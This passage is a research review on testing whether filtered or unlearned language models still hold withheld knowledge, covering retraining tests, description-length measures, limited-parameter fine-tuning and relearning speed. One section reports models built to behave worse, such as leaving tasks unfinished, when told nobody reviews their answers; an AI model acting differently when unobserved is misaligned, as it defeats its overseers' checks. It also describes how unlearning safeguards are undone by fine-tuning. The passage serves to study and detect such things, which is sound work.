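If fine-tuning on correct labels fails to draw out the facts the student is meant to lack, that may be enough to make recall an unlikely explanation for a weak-to-strong gain. Training on weak labels is itself a form of fine-tuning, and flawed labels are unlikely to draw out facts that correct ones could not. The argument is weaker if the weak-to-strong run uses more examples than the test did, trains for longer, or uses a different method such as reinforcement learning.

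A student that fails these tests may still have the knowledge in its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had memorized people's biographies almost word for word, yet scored only 9.7 percent on questions about those people. A ceiling also depends on the methods available when it was measured. For example, a test of Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off would have missed many facts that the model could produce with reasoning on. Researchers who report a ceiling should therefore list the prompts, question formats, number of attempts, training examples and training steps, and say whether they allowed reasoning. The result is more convincing if the same methods can recover knowledge planted in a copy of the student.

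## Does fine-tuning reveal knowledge or teach it?

Fine-tuning can draw out knowledge that prompting misses, but it can also add knowledge. A student might get 27 percent of four-option questions on the target subject right, then 70 percent after fine-tuning on 500 similar questions. Those scores are consistent with two explanations. The student may have known the answers already and needed the training only to produce them, in which case fine-tuning *elicited* the knowledge and the attempt to withhold it failed. Or the 500 examples may have *taught* it the subject, and the knowledge may have been missing before fine-tuning.

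Researchers can try to tell whether fine-tuning revealed knowledge or taught it by testing the student on facts that the fine-tuning examples could not have taught. They can also measure how much information the student takes in during fine-tuning, since a student that already has a skill should need less information.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

The retraining test devised by Deeb and Roger uses independent facts, meaning that knowing some of them is no help in guessing the rest. In their set of invented birthdays, for example, Aidan Li was born in 1965 and Alla Nelles in 1936, and neither date gives any clue to the other. The test has three steps:

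1. Split the facts at random into a training set, T, and a test set, V.
2. Fine-tune the model on T.
3. Question it about V.

Fine-tuning on T can familiarize the model with the style of question and undo a general tendency to suppress such answers, but it can't teach the answers in V. If the model gets more of those right than it could by guessing, it must already have stored some of them.

Deeb and Roger designed the test for unlearning and ran it mainly on Llama 3 8B. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and *gradient difference*, which makes the unwanted text less probable while continuing ordinary training on other text. Three of their four collections of facts came from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and the filtered WMDP questions on hazardous subjects. They first had to teach the model the fourth, the birthdays,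 by fine-tuning. They divided the questions into sets of 157, trained on four (628 questions) and tested on a fifth, then repeated this with a different test set.

They also gave the original model, before any unlearning, the same training on T. This allowed them to calculate

recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model on V / accuracy of original model on V

with both accuracies measured after the training on T. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method, at settings that cost the model no more than 5 percent of its accuracy on other subjects. Harsher unlearning did not solve the problem. On the historical years, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25 percent, and retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material.

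### Correcting for guesses

The recovery rate is a ratio of raw accuracies, so it never starts from zero. Suppose that the original model gets 80 percent of V right. A model with no trace of the facts would still get about 25 percent by guessing, and its recovery rate would be 25/80, or 31 percent. Subtracting the guesses from both scores gives a fairer measure:

corrected rate = (unlearned − guessing) / (original − guessing)

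In this example, a recovery rate of 88 percent means that the unlearned model scored 70.4 percent. The corrected rate is 45.4/55, or 83 percent. The conclusion still holds, because most of the information was evidently still in the weights.

The correction matters more for the birthdays. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35 percent after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Those two results are compatible with no recovery at all. If the original model scored 90 percent, pure guessing would give a rate of 28 percent, and the control model's best accuracy on birthdays it had never seen, 31.2 percent, would give a rate of 35 percent.

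The control is a better baseline than 25 percent because reporting the best results inflates its score too. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, measured accuracy after each of six passes through T, and reported the best results. Their margin of error, up to 5.5 percentage points, does not account for this selection.

Deeb and Roger suspect that the birthdays behaved differently from facts learned in pretraining because fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. They tried only one collection of fine-tuned facts, so this is a conjecture. But if it is right, checking a test by planting facts in a copy of the student may be misleading, because facts planted by a short round of fine-tuning may be a poor substitute for facts that leaked in during pretraining.

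The birthday results also depended heavily on the details of the dataset. In an early version, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information after unlearning. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and retraining then failed to recover most of the information for two of the three methods.

### Using the test on a student

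Researchers could compare a filtered student with an unfiltered twin, since the student has no original version, and use a reference model to estimate guessing. All three models would train on T. If the student then scored 38 percent on V, the reference model 33 percent and the twin 83 percent, the corrected rate would be (38 − 33)/(83 − 33), or 10 percent. The student would have about a tenth of the knowledge that this test can detect in the twin.

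The test may be less sensitive for such a student than for an unlearned model. Unlearning suppresses T and V by the same procedure, so training that restores T is likely to help restore V too. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that this could fail if unlearning hid each fact separately, for example in different layers. To try to build a difficult case, they taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98 percent accuracy. Then they trained only the second half to unlearn some people's birthdays while keeping other people's, so that the model could not suppress birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35 percent on the birthdays it was meant to forget and was 82 percent on the rest. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other forgotten ones to 83 percent.

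The test also succeeded against RepNoise, a method meant to make a model resistant to fine-tuning, though only after an extensive search for good training settings.

But no shared mechanism suppresses the facts that a data filter misses, so the training has no suppression to reverse. These facts may instead be hard to retrieve. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, models had memorized facts about a set of people, but fine-tuning on questions about half of them brought out few of the facts about the other half. A good score on V is therefore strong evidence that the student has target knowledge, but a poor score is weaker evidence that it does not.

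### Measuring how much the student absorbs

The retraining test works only for independent facts, not for skills. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much generalizable information the student takes from its training examples. The approach is related to Voita and Titov's description length for probes, except that the student itself learns instead of a probe.

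For each training example i, researchers record the student's loss on the correct label just before they update the student on that example. Call this ℓᵢ. When training is complete, they measure the student's average loss on new examples, L. The *excess description length*, or EDL, is

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

The losses are in bits. A loss of 1 bit means the student gave the correct label a probability of 50 percent, and a loss of 0.1 bits means a probability of about 93 percent. Training may continue for several passes through the examples, but the sum includes only the losses from the first pass.

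Suppose two students each train on 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Both begin by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and finish at 0.1 bits. The quick student's loss stays at 1 bit for ten examples and then drops to 0.1. Only those ten examples have a loss above the final value, each by 0.9 bits, so its EDL is 9 bits. The slow student's loss falls steadily over all 10,000 examples, averaging 0.45 bits above its final value, so its EDL is about 4,500 bits.

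The students started and finished with the same scores, but the slow one absorbed 500 times as much information. The obvious explanation is that the quick student already had the skill and needed a few examples to show it which skill the questions required, while the slow student had to learn the skill.

A few bits can have a large effect if they select among things the student can already do. Suppose the student has eight equally likely ways of answering, and only one would answer "yes" to a certain question. A "yes" label on that question then identifies the right way to answer all future questions. The student had given "yes" a probability of one in eight, so the label supplies 3 bits. Labels this informative are rare, however. Averaged over both possible labels, this example would supply only 0.54 bits, and no yes-or-no label can average more than one bit.

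### When nothing generalizes

Subtracting the final loss on new examples excludes memorization from the total. If the labels are random coin flips, the student can memorize them over many passes, but its loss on new examples stays at 1 bit. Its loss on each training example is also about 1 bit on the first pass, so the EDL is close to zero. Donoway and colleagues report that the EDL fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the labels.

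The same reasoning applies to independent facts. A student that lacks the invented birthdays learns almost nothing from T that generalizes, however thoroughly it memorizes T, because nothing in T helps with V. If the student has the birthdays in hidden form, training on T may lower its loss on V, and the EDL will then be small but positive. For such facts, accuracy on V already shows whether the student had the knowledge, so the EDL adds little. The EDL is more useful for skills, where learning from some examples helps with others.

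A low EDL can therefore mean that the student learned nothing, needed only a few hints, or could already do the task before training. To tell these apart, researchers have to look at how much the student improved as well as the number of bits.

### How the count changes with more data

Donoway and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement with training sets of different sizes. When fine-tuning elicits a skill, they expect the EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows, because the later examples add almost nothing. When fine-tuning teaches a skill, the EDL per example may rise at first.

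They illustrate this with a simplified student that has to learn K separate ideas, each from a single example. Every training example involves one of these ideas at random. If an unfamiliar idea costs 1 bit more than a familiar one, then after n examples

EDL ≈ K[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

The table compares this student, with K set to 100, with the quick student described above. It gives the EDL per example in bits.

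| Training examples | Quick student | Student learning 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 179 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.10 |

With 50 examples, both students have absorbed about 9 bits. The quick student has finished improving by then, while the other has not yet seen about 61 of its 100 ideas. The total number of bits alone doesn't show this difference. With larger training sets, the total for the student learning 100 ideas rises to a peak at about 1.8 examples per idea and then falls, while the quick student's total only falls.

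Real skills do not divide so neatly into ideas, and other effects can distort the curve. For example, most tasks require a particular answer format, such as a sentence beginning "The answer is". A student learns the format quickly whether or not it knows the subject, which adds bits early in training. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself.

EDL also depends on the training settings. If the quick student had trained at a much lower learning rate and taken 100 examples to adjust instead of ten, its EDL would have been 90 bits, even though it started with the same knowledge. Researchers should therefore train every model they compare in the same way.

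Knowledge that covers only a small part of the subject has little effect on the average loss. If fine-tuning draws out hidden knowledge relevant to 1 percent of the questions, and this lowers the loss on those questions by 2 bits, the average loss falls by only 0.02 bits. An experimenter who suspects that one topic slipped through the filter would do better to measure the loss on that topic separately.

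### What happened in real models

The abstract of *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that eliciting a capability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning.

The researchers needed separate evidence of which capabilities the models already had, because inferring this from low bit counts would have made the argument circular. The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Donoway and colleagues controlled the model's prior knowledge. They first taught it a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. The earlier training reduced that amount by a factor of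 roughly 10 to 100. Since the target task had not changed, the reduction must have come from what the model had learned beforehand.

### Changing only a few parameters

Another way to limit how much a student can learn is to train only a few of its parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper led by Donoway, measured how many parameters researchers have to train to improve a model. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the performance gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

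Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained a few numbers that each shift many of the model's weights in a fixed pattern, instead of adjusting the weights individually. Training 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, raised accuracy from 76 to 91 percent.

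Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold a course in school mathematics, so the model must have had most of the ability before fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in its weights and that only its style had to change, for instance towards longer answers, but they did not test this directly. Their paper also cites another team's evaluation, in which the same model scored 88.2 percent before fine-tuning. Much of the apparent gain may therefore reflect how the model handled one test's prompts and answer format.

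The number of parameters needed depends on the kind of training. When Morris and colleagues trained the 13 parameters on written solutions instead of with reinforcement learning, the model reached only 83 percent. They think supervised fine-tuning did worse because it makes a model learn every detail of a solution, including its wording, while reinforcement learning uses only whether the model's answer was right. A researcher who used written solutions could wrongly conclude that this model had less to elicit.

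The number of trained parameters needed to reach a given score also depends on the model. Larger models needed fewer than smaller ones in the same family, and Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many as Llama models. Morris and colleagues note that the Qwen result may fit earlier findings that Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make it a case of leakage. They also mention differences in architecture as a possible cause, and their experiments can't determine the cause.

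A very small update could also be useful for testing facts. An update of thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold at most 208 bits, enough to store the answers to about 104 four-option questions at 2 bits each. If a student trained this way on 628 independent questions then answered nearly all of them correctly, most of the answers would have to come from its existing weights, or from good guesses based on what it had learned. Researchers could therefore test the student on the same facts they trained it on. Failure would prove little, because such a small update might not be able to bring out facts the student knows.

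### Simple tasks are cheap to learn

A student may need few bits or few parameters to learn a completely new task if the task is easy. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" whenever a question contains a number. A capable student that had never seen this rule could learn it from a handful of examples. Its EDL would be as low as that of a student recalling something it already knew.

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) showed in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* that networks with no prior knowledge can learn some tasks by training few parameters. They started with random weights and restricted training to a limited number of randomly chosen directions. A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 directions to recognize handwritten digits with 90 percent of the accuracy of ordinary training. A network with a design better suited to the task needed about 290. By the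 same measure, balancing an inverted pendulum was about 100 times easier than recognizing digits. These networks had no knowledge to elicit, so a small number of trained parameters can't by itself be evidence of prior knowledge.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, deal with this problem in their definition of the information a model has about a task. They consider the shortest computer program that performs the task to a given standard, and compare its length with and without access to the model:

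information in the model = shortest program without it − shortest program with it

For an easy task, the program is short with or without the model, so the difference in length is small even though the model needs little help. For the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits was enough to bring Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent, while a program that solved them without any model would presumably be very long.

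In practice, nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program. Finding a program that works gives only an upper limit, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that the length without a model is particularly difficult to estimate. They did compare a pretrained Olmo 3 7B with a copy that had random weights. After the best adaptation they could find, the pretrained model scored 67.6 percent on GSM8K, a test of mathematics, and the random one scored 1.1 percent. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the scores were 68.5 and 26.6 percent. Pretraining therefore accounted for almost all of the mathematics score, but the random model still reached more than a third of the pretrained model's score on IFEval.

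As with probes, a copy of the student with random weights is too crude a baseline for a withholding experiment, because it also lacks the general competence the student is supposed to keep.

A high bit count does not prove that the knowledge is absent either. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, although a shorter one may exist. After its developers trained it further, a program of about 10,000 bits brought it close to its best performance. The further training included GSM8K's training problems, which may partly explain why the program could be so much shorter.

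### Comparing models under the same limit

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports comparisons of this kind for hidden behaviours. The team built pairs of models that were alike except that one behaved badly when told that nobody would review its answers, for example by leaving a task unfinished, while the other always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompt designed to expose the bad behaviour failed to distinguish the two models. The team then fine-tuned both on open examples of the bad behaviour, updating only a fraction of the parameters. When they updated 5 percent, the model with the hidden behaviour adopted it more fully than its partner in all five pairs.

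The difference between the two models depended on what fraction of the parameters the team trained. If they trained too few, neither model learned anything, and if they trained too many, both learned the behaviour. The difference was clearest at 3 to 10 percent for most behaviours, but at 10 to 50 percent for unfinished tasks.

Kane and colleagues also tried the test without the partner models. They trained each model on all five behaviours and checked whether it learned its own most easily. This worked for four of the models but failed for the one that left tasks unfinished, because that behaviour was hard for every model to learn this way, including the one that already had it. A matched reference model avoids this problem because both models are trained on the same behaviour.

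These experiments concerned behaviours that the models were capable of but rarely showed, and the method may work differently for missing facts or skills. Kane and colleagues have not established how often it gives false positives or false negatives. Anyone adapting it to a weak-to-strong student would also have to choose the fraction of parameters in advance, perhaps using models already known to have or lack the knowledge. Otherwise they could try many fractions and report whichever one happened to show a difference, or whichever one happened to show no difference.

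## What does the speed of relearning show?

Kane and colleagues limited how many parameters a model could change. Researchers can also leave every parameter free and count how many training steps the model needs to relearn the knowledge. The idea goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist who tested his own memory in the 1880s with lists of nonsense syllables. If he could no longer recite a list but relearned it faster than a new one, he must have kept some trace of it.

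Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, reprint the figures from one of Ebbinghaus’s experiments. Learning six new lists of 16 syllables took him 1,270 seconds on average. Lists he had gone through eight times the day before took 1,167 seconds, and lists he had gone through 64 times took 454, which is 64 percent less than the new lists. Murre and Dros (2015) report in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* that one person spent 70 hours learning and relearning such lists, with results similar to Ebbinghaus’s.

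### Savings in a language model

Ebbinghaus could compare his second attempt at a list with his first. Nobody observes the first time a student model meets leaked knowledge, so a reference model has to supply the comparison:

savings = 1 − (student's steps / reference model's steps)

Both models train on the target knowledge until they reach the same score. If the student needs 150 steps and the reference model needs 200, the savings are 25 percent. The savings are zero if both models need the same number of steps, and negative if the student needs more.

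A step count can't be interpreted without a reference model, because it depends on the learning rate, the target score, the difficulty of the subject and the number of examples in each step. O'Brien and colleagues list earlier fine-tuning tests that ran for up to 3,000 steps with one example per step, and others that ran for up to 500 steps with as many as 128 examples per step. The tests with fewer steps could therefore process about 21 times as many examples.

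Easy tasks take few steps to learn, just as they need few bits or trained parameters. In an extreme case from Rosati and colleagues, a model multiplies its input by a single weight. The input is either +1 or −1, and the right answer is the same as the input. If the weight is zero, the output carries no information about the answer, but one training step of the right size moves the weight to 1 and makes every answer correct. A reference model of the same design would also need one step, so the savings would be zero.

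The choice of reference model can change the sign of the result. Rosati and colleagues taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to recognize two categories of news story, then scrubbed that knowledge with further training. The scrubbed model relearned the categories in 252 updates on average. A copy with random weights failed to learn them in 1,000 updates, so the savings relative to that copy are at least about 75 percent. A copy with the same pretraining that had never been taught the categories needed only 75 updates, so the savings relative to that one are −236 percent. Neither copy matched the scrubbed model well. The random copy had no general competence, and the pretrained copy classified only 34 percent of stories correctly in the categories the scrubbed model was meant to keep, compared with 96 percent for the scrubbed model.

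### Models trained on filtered data

*Deep Ignorance* contains the longest of the fine-tuning tests that O'Brien and colleagues list. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on data with most of the text on weapons-relevant biology removed. To build the filter, the team had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject and then recheck them, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms. It caught 98 percent of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were relevant. Most of the test documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, so the filter may miss more in other kinds of text.

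O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered subject. They report that the filtered models resisted this training for the full 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge after pretraining, failed within several hundred steps at most. If a suppressed model recovers after 500 steps and a filtered reference model has not reached the same level after 10,000, the savings in training steps exceed 95 percent.

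Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the target subject quickly undid circuit-breaking, one of the suppression methods, but left the filtered models' scores on that subject unchanged. The knowledge that came back must therefore have been in the suppressed models already.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. They did well on questions about a paper when the prompt included its abstract. This is a weakness in a safeguard, because somebody could paste in what the model lacks. But it is encouraging for a weak-to-strong experiment, because it suggests that the models had lost the facts and kept the ability to understand them. When circuit-breaking was added, the filtered models failed the questions even with the answer in the prompt.

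Rathi and Radford measured how many tokens of medical papers each of their models needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, using the learning rate that got each model there fastest. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, and about nine times as many as a model trained with whole documents filtered out. Relative to the token-filtered model, the savings are 92 percent for the unlearned model and 88 percent for the document-filtered one. Document filtering therefore seems to leave a model with a good deal that makes medicine easier to learn, though some of it may be familiarity with medical vocabulary. The unlearned model started out worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered ones, but its loss dropped almost as soon as fine-tuning began.

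### Knowledge confined to one part of the network

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the harm from documents that a filter misses. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights, which the team set to zero after training. Biology in unlabelled articles should mostly end up in the reserved weights too, because they already handle the subject.

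This worked well in a smaller test with English and Spanish stories. A model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens kept about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of that amount. The team calculated this equivalent by training ordinary models on known amounts of Spanish and measuring how well each predicted it. The same approach could make relearning speed easier to interpret. Researchers could compare the student's speed with that of reference models that had each seen a known amount of target text, and so estimate how large a leak it corresponds to.

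Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the Wikipedia model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. They did the same with three alternatives. The reference in the table is the strictly filtered model, whose training data also lacked medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

| Method | Steps to recover | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Strict filter | 350 | 0% |
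| Reserved weights | 350 | 0% |
| Filter for biology only | 325 | 7% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 86% |

The model with reserved weights was also slightly worse at general text, which could have slowed its learning. To check this, the team stopped filtered models early in pretraining, when they were just as poor at general text, and fine-tuned them as well. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the model with reserved weights had the same learning curve as the early-stopped model filtered for biology only. Some of its apparent advantage over that filter may therefore have come from being worse at general text.

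Reserving weights is much less effective once a model has the knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same rule to a model that had already finished pretraining. With the reserved part removed, the model still scored 68.4 percent on a test of hazardous knowledge. The rule had kept new material out of the original weights but had not removed the knowledge already in them.

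### The same outputs at a different speed

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the link between slow relearning and missing knowledge. They changed a model's weights without changing any of its outputs, and this altered how fast the model learned.

Their method uses the attention heads, the parts of a language model that control how much each token draws on others. A head multiplies one token's activations by a matrix of query weights and another's by a matrix of key weights, then combines the results into a score. Multiplying all the query weights by a number α and dividing all the key weights by α doesn't change the score. But fine-tuning adjusts the two sets separately.

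A model with two weights shows what happens. Suppose that its output is q × k, that the correct output is 2, and that each training step changes each weight by

0.01 × (2 − output) × (the other weight)

The three versions are the same function before training, with an output of 1, but they learn at different speeds. With q = 1 and k = 1, one step moves the output to 1.02. With q = 8 and k = 1/8, one step moves it to 1.64. With q = 1/24 and k = 24, one step moves it to 6.76, far past the target.

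For the general case, write θ for the original weights and Aθ for the rescaled ones, where A is an invertible matrix that leaves the outputs unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent on the rescaled weights has the same effect as this update to the original ones:

θ_new = θ − η P ∇L(θ), where P = A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate and ∇L(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Without rescaling, P has no effect. In a rescaled attention head, P multiplies each change to the query weights by 1/α² and each change to the key weights by α². If α is 8, the key weights learn as if the learning rate were 64 times as large, and the query weights as if it were 1/64 as large. The mutual information between the weights and any fact stays the same, because the rescaling is reversible. So the amount of information in the weights can't by itself determine how fast a model relearns.

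Rosati and colleagues tried this on two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, fine-tuning them on multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject. The update counts in the table are medians over three runs, and the accuracies are averages at the end of training.

| Model | α | Updates to 60% training accuracy | Training accuracy | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
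| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Suppose the unfiltered model is the student being tested and the filtered model is the reference. As released, the student has savings of 17 percent, which correctly suggests that it has more knowledge than the reference. After rescaling, its savings are −50 percent, although its knowledge has not changed. Rescaling only the reference model brings the savings to zero.

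The experiment was small. Each run made 293 updates in one pass through the training questions, and all runs used the same learning rate. The team recorded accuracy only every 25 updates, so 125 and 150 are consecutive readings, and the true savings could be anywhere from about 1 to 33 percent, not necessarily the reported 17. The 100 other questions are too few to tell whether the remaining six-point gap between the rescaled filtered model and the original unfiltered one is real.

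Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* was "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". Their evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific papers for 10,000 steps, a different and much longer test than Rosati's. Nobody had rescaled the original models, which came from the same training procedure. Filtering may have happened to leave the weights in a form that learns slowly, but nobody has shown this. Rosati's experiment does show that relearning speed can change a great deal while knowledge stays fixed. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

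The effect was larger for the scrubbed BERT-Tiny, where rescaling with α = 32 cut relearning time from 280 updates to 25 in one run. The team tried three learning rates on each version, and both versions did best at the highest, so a wider range of rates might have narrowed the gap.

Rosati and colleagues gave a small Pythia model the same amount of target training at different points in a longer run, and it tended to relearn faster when that training came late. Documents that slip through a filter early in pretraining might therefore speed up relearning less than if they slipped through near the end.

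### Training that slows relearning on purpose

Developers can also make a model slow to learn a subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that used some of those documents to make medical text less probable. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, using the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest for each.

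At about a billion weights, the filtered model needed 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning and the suppressed model needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. With the filtered model as the reference, the suppressed model has savings of about −1,900 percent. Yet the suppressed model had trained on medical documents that the filtered model never saw, although only to make them less probable. Suppression also increased the fine-tuning needed in a small model whose ordinary training data still included the medical documents. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

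Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the suppressed models learn slowly because they hold less medical knowledge or because they organize it in a way that is harder to build on. Poor performance at the start does not explain the slow learning. The team suppressed two models with 113 million weights in slightly different ways, and although one ended up far worse than the other at predicting medical papers, the two then needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning. All the models eventually caught up, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of what the largest suppressed model had trained on.

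*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a more direct way to slow learning. Many units in a language model pass their input through a curve that is almost flat for very negative values. Fine-tuning changes a unit's weights in proportion to the curve's slope, so the weights hardly change where the curve is flat. The method pushes selected units into this flat region, which blocks some of the ways the model could learn the forbidden subject.

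A team that trained its own student by filtering alone knows that nobody deliberately slowed the student's relearning. The team can't be as sure about an unlearned student, or about one that another developer trained.

### Which comparisons remain informative

Relearning speed is most useful when the student and the reference model have the same architecture, training procedure and amount of pretraining, and differ only in the target data. The reference also needs a stricter filter than the student, because two models with the same filter will have the same leaks. As with probes, researchers should run the test on an unfiltered twin to confirm that the test can detect the knowledge.

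Researchers should choose the learning rate separately for each model, as Rathi and Radford did, and as Glarou and Jaggi did. Rosati and colleagues show why with a small classifier on top of a frozen Pythia model. They made copies that gave identical outputs but differed in the scale of one fixed matrix. At the same learning rate, one copy typically reached the target accuracy in one step and another needed about 306. Raising the second copy's learning rate by the right factor makes it learn exactly like the first.

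Changing the learning rate can't undo the rescaling of attention heads, because the rescaling makes some weights learn faster and others slower. Optimizers such as Adam, which change each weight by a similar amount whatever the size of its gradient, reduce the effect from a factor of α² to roughly α. A simple precaution is to rescale every head in both models so that its query and key weights have the same overall size. A model and its rescaled copy would then be identical again. This removes only one source of error, because networks contain other pairs of weights that can be rescaled in the same way.

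For independent facts, researchers could avoid this problem by comparing two copies of the student. They would train one on the correct answers and the other on wrong answers that would seem just as plausible to a model without the facts, such as real birth years shuffled among the people. Both copies start from the same weights, so any rescaling affects them equally. If the student lacks the facts, it should learn both sets at the same speed on average, whatever the optimizer. If it consistently learns the correct answers faster, its weights must contain some information about them. Ebbinghaus made a similar comparison when he tested his own memory on old and new lists. Equal speeds would be weaker evidence that the student lacks the facts, because fine-tuning can fail to reach a stored fact, as it did with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

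A skill has no equally plausible wrong version, so testing for one still requires a reference model. Researchers can then also train the student and the reference model on an unrelated subject that is new to both. If the student learns that subject slowly too, it is probably a slow learner in general. Ebbinghaus had the opposite problem of getting faster with practice at the task itself. He spent a long time learning lists before he began to record results. A model may similarly learn faster because it is familiar with multiple-choice questions.

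Murre and Chessa note that savings are unreliable when the target score is perfect recall, and that a lower target, such as 80 or 50 percent, helps. The sizes of two savings can be compared only if learning proceeds at a steady rate. Ebbinghaus's learning was close to steady, but fine-tuning usually brings rapid gains at first and slower ones later, so savings of 40 percent do not mean twice as much knowledge as savings of 20 percent. Researchers can report the number of steps needed to reach each of several scores, measured on facts outside the fine-tuning set.

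Training on unrelated text, as O'Brien and colleagues did with Wikipedia, doesn't require counting steps. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Distance Is Not Enough*, using the invented author profiles in TOFU. They used RMU to make a Llama model with a billion weights unlearn some of the profiles, then fine-tuned it only on profiles it was meant to keep. Its score for reproducing the forgotten profiles rose from 0.105 to 0.412, while a reference model that had never seen those profiles stayed at about 0.06. A rise like this is good evidence of hidden knowledge, but a flat score is weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent. Chen and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training text activates its input. If the suppression lies in weights that respond only to the target subject, training on unrelated text will leave it in place.

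## How much does a null result prove?

Deeb and Roger tested their models on sets of 157 four-option questions. Suppose a student gets 39 right, almost exactly the 25 percent expected from guessing. A student that knows some of the facts could easily get the same score, so the score doesn't prove that the student knows none of them.

### The margin around a chance score

If a student guesses on n four-option questions, the standard error of its score is

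√(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

With 157 questions this is about 3.5 percentage points. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 standard errors, or about 6.8 points. A student that knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest should score

0.25 + 0.75k

The result is compatible with a true accuracy of 31.8 percent, which corresponds to k = 0.068/0.75, or about 9 percent. The test therefore can't rule out that the student knows 14 of the 157 facts.

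Lowering this bound to 1 percent requires a margin of 0.75 points. Because the margin shrinks only with the square root of n, this takes about 12,800 questions, 82 times as many. Few subjects have that many independent facts. WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP question set on hazardous subjects, has 1,273 questions, which gives a bound of about 3.2 percent.

Open questions are more efficient when the answers are practically impossible to guess. A student that could state 2 percent of the facts would get none of 157 questions right only about 4 percent of the time, and 300 questions without a correct answer are enough to rule out a student that could state 1 percent. But such a result only bounds how many facts the student will state in its own words, and models often fail to state facts that they would pick from a list.

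These calculations also assume that the questions sample the target knowledge independently. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the 200 invented authors in TOFU, ten for each author. If a few authors' profiles had leaked into a student's training data, the student might know all ten answers about each of those authors and none about the others. The set would then be closer to a sample of 200 independent questions than of 2,000.

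### Fixing the limit in advance

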